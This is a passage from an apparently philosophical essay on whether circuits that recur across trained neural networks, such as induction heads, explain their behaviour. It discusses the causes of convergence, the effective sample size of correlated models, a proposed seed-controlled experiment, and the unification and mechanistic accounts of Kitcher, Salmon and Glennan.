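where θ_t is the list of weights after t steps, L is the loss and η is the step size. If η is small enough and the loss is smooth, each step can in principle be undone. Someone with the exact final weights and a full record of the training could then work back to the initial weights.

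But a training derivation shows only that a circuit is present, and many different starting points lead to the same circuit. Nobody can tell from a network's curve detectors which seed it started from, or whether it was trained on ImageNet or Places365. Convergence therefore makes it about as easy to infer a circuit from a behaviour as the reverse, but much harder to infer a network's origin from its circuits than to infer the circuits from the origin.

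A training derivation thus has roughly the form of an origin-and-development explanation, and Kitcher's criteria can often give it the right direction. It is less informative than the flagpole's because a single premise covers the entire development, and that premise may rest on counting alone. For induction heads, researchers have changed the architecture and the incentive to copy and seen the circuit change. These experiments, not the number of patterns, show that the regularity is unlike the one about the club. Kitcher could answer that we learned to interpret experiments causally through earlier unification. Even if he is right about the history, a researcher choosing between a forward and a backward derivation today needs the results of interventions.

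### Proposed causes of convergence

A known cause of convergence would better support the counted premise. Simon and colleagues suggest that much of the similarity between networks may come from structure in their data. Natural images and sounds share many statistical properties. Word frequencies in text follow Zipf's law, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Images and text are also both hierarchical, with small parts forming larger ones.

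If structure in the data causes circuits to recur, networks with different architectures should converge when their data share that structure, and should stop converging on the same solution when researchers remove it. A circuit that survived the removal would count against this idea, as would different circuits in networks trained on the same data by different learning rules. Simon and colleagues cite studies in which language models became more similar to vision models as they got better at predicting text. This is suggestive, since the two kinds of model learn from different data about the same world. But Simon and colleagues warn that the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity. The results also concern representations, which networks can share without sharing circuits.

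They mention other possible causes, in simplified settings. One is the law of large numbers. If a layer has enough random features, their average behaviour will be nearly the same in every network, whatever the seed. This predicts that wider networks will agree more and that even untrained networks will agree, as Mahner and colleagues found. Another is that gradient descent is biased towards particular solutions, in which case a different learning rule could lead to different ones.

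Cao and Yamins instead argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two networks that succeed are more likely to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle. The claim that harder tasks have fewer solutions is trivial if "harder" means that every network that can do the hard task can also do the easy one. It also doesn't follow that the networks are more likely to be alike, because, as *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) points out, a few very different solutions can be more diverse than many nearly identical ones. Suppose an easy task has 100 solutions, of which 99 are almost the same and one is very different. Two solutions picked at random will differ substantially only 2 per cent of the time. If a harder task rules out 98 of the similar solutions, the two that remain will be very different from each other.

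The principle therefore needs testing. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, such as remembering a signal or keeping track of a position. They made the tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, and in one task also by making the network remember something for longer or give an extra answer. They compared networks trained from different seeds by how their internal activity changed over time, their weights, and how well they handled longer trials than they had trained on.

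| Change | Internal dynamics | Weights | Performance on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler or sparser weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning here means how far training changes a network's initial features. The first row supports the contravariance principle for dynamics but not for weights. Huang and colleagues think harder tasks push each network's weights further from their random starting points, and so further from the weights of other networks.

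Some of the difference in weights may not affect the networks' outputs. The comparison allowed for neurons being in a different order, but it still counted networks as different if they differed only in the sign of a neuron's activity, with its connections adjusted to produce the same outputs. A circuit is less detailed than a full set of weights and more detailed than a pattern of activity, so the experiment leaves open whether harder tasks make circuits more alike.

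Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give the principle a mathematical form. Suppose that, in two neighbouring layers, one can convert network A's activity into network B's by multiplying it by a fixed matrix and adding constants. They prove that many individual neurons in the earlier layer must then match as well, apart from scaling. The proportion is at least

m / d,

where d is the number of neurons in A's layer and m is the smallest number that any network of this design has to use there to do the task as well. If d is 512 and the task needs at least 384, three-quarters of the neurons match. The reason is that a neuron which cuts off at zero puts a kink in the next layer's response. The conversion can't remove kinks, so the two networks must have them in the same places.

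A second theorem concerns *minimal* networks, which have no redundant neurons in any layer. If two such networks agree at the last layer, they generally agree at the earlier layers too. Yamins and Nayebi extend the results to the attention heads and neurons of transformers, but not to the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. They expect networks to match there only after a conversion, which fits McCann's finding that activity in different seeds matched better after a rotation.

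The theorems assume that real networks are close to minimal and that training does not favour the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave both assumptions for future research to test. McCann's pairs of small transformers had nearly identical outputs, but their weights matched poorly. One could reply that these transformers weren't minimal, but one would have to measure this separately, for example by removing neurons or retraining with narrower layers. Otherwise no mismatch could count against the theory. Minimality also resembles the pressure towards simplicity that Freeborn considers a condition for unified networks, so both proposals depend on how much redundancy remains after training.

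Even if both assumptions hold, the theorems imply only that two solutions will be alike. This could help explain why a hundred networks share a circuit, but not why they share that particular circuit.

There is also evidence that agreement between networks can come from training even when the task doesn't require it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised new networks for resembling earlier ones. The new networks solved the same tasks in ways that ordinary training had not found. The tasks were fairly simple, however, and harder ones might allow fewer alternatives.

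### Why a hundred models can be worth two

It is hard to choose between these causes by surveying existing models, because the models share so much. Many language models are transformers trained with similar code on overlapping collections of web text. If they all contain a circuit, any of these shared factors could be responsible, so the models don't count as separate pieces of evidence.

Statisticians have a formula for this. If every pair of n observations has the same correlation ρ, an average over them is only as precise as an average over

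n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With a hundred models and a correlation of 0.5, n_eff is about 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is only about 9. Nobody has measured ρ for circuits, but language models do resemble others in their own family. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2020 comparison in which representations were more similar within families of models than between them.

Whether networks count as independent evidence also depends on the question. A hundred training runs of one Pythia model that differ only in their random seed are independent evidence about what that training set-up produces, but they are closer to a single observation about language models in general. A survey of models from a hundred companies would cover more set-ups, but researchers could not tell which of the many differences and similarities mattered.

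Researchers can introduce further dependence themselves. If they look for the same known circuit in every model with the same software, any mistake in the method will recur too.

### Changing one factor at a time

A controlled experiment could separate the proposed causes. Researchers would first define the circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. They would then train a small transformer from many random seeds and count how often the circuit appears. If it appeared for all of 59 seeds, they could be 95 per cent confident that the set-up produces it at least 95 per cent of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

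Next they would change one ingredient at a time and train the same number of seeds again.

| Change | Cause under test | Expected result if the cause matters | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the training text so that the repeated name is always the one mentioned first | Structure in the data | Most seeds learn to answer by position | Most seeds keep the original circuit |
| Train the model to predict the next four words instead of one | Difficulty of the task | Circuits vary less between seeds | Circuits vary as much or more |
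| Use a different learning rule | Bias in training | Seeds reach the same accuracy with another circuit | The circuit stays the same |
| Replace some attention layers with Mamba layers | Architecture | The procedure changes | New components carry out the same procedure |

The second change makes the task harder in the required sense, since a model that can predict the next four words can also predict the next one. But the researchers could see whether circuits vary less only if the circuits already varied before the change, so they might have to start with a smaller model or a stricter description of the circuit.

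Changing only one factor is difficult. For example, widening a network usually weakens its feature learning, so Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rate in a way that kept feature learning constant. In the experiment on names, researchers would have to compare networks with similar accuracy. Otherwise, a network might lack the circuit simply because it had learned less.

A circuit can also depend on more than one factor. Induction heads need both a suitable architecture and suitable text, so changing either one can prevent them from forming. But if either of two factors can produce a circuit alone, changing one at a time would make it look as if neither matters. Testing all six pairs of changes as well would bring the total to 11 conditions and 649 networks, which is feasible if the networks are small.

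### Combining causes and unification

The objections about clubs and planets suggest that a unification theory of explanation also needs causation. Schurz and Lambert's theory adds it by stipulation. As Gijsbers describes it, the theory gives arguments from cause to effect a unification bonus and arguments from effect to cause a penalty. This ensures that causes explain effects rather than the reverse, but it gives up Kitcher's hope of deriving causation from unification.

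Salmon, the main defender of the causal-mechanical account, proposed a less formal combination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1989 survey of theories of explanation ends by advocating a "rapprochement" between the two approaches. In one of his examples, a boy is holding a helium balloon in an aircraft, and the balloon moves forwards when the aircraft accelerates for take-off. One explanation is that the rear wall pushes on the air, so the pressure is higher at the back and drives the balloon towards the front. Another uses Einstein's principle that acceleration has the same local effects as gravity, so the balloon moves forwards for the same reason that it rises when the aircraft is standing still. Salmon thought that both were good explanations and gave different kinds of understanding.

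A circuit derivation backed by ablation resembles the explanation in terms of air pressure. Nothing in interpretability yet resembles the explanation in terms of Einstein's principle, though a general theory of learning might. Salmon's proposal would let researchers accept causal explanations of individual networks now and look for the more general kind later, but it gives less guidance about what to do when the two kinds of explanation conflict.

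Stuart Glennan's 2002 proposal fits circuits more closely. Salmon had described mechanisms as networks of particular causal processes and interactions. Glennan described a mechanism as a complex system whose parts interact in regular ways to produce a behaviour, so that changing one part predictably changes others. He argued that mechanistic explanations can also provide understanding through unification, because many systems can contain the same kind of mechanism.

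On Glennan's view, a recurring circuit unifies networks because the same kinds of parts interact in the same way in each. The members of the Rotary club share no such mechanism, as far as anyone knows. The backward derivation, from a model's behaviour to its circuit, also fails to explain the circuit, because the behaviour is not a part that helps to produce it. Researchers can test both points by intervening, which makes Glennan's view easier to apply to networks than Kitcher's.

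It answers the many-models question even if no one knows why the circuit recurs. To answer the shared-mechanism question, researchers would have to treat training as the mechanism and show how its parts, such as the examples, the loss and the weight updates, interact to build the circuit. They have begun to do this for induction heads, mostly in small or simplified models.
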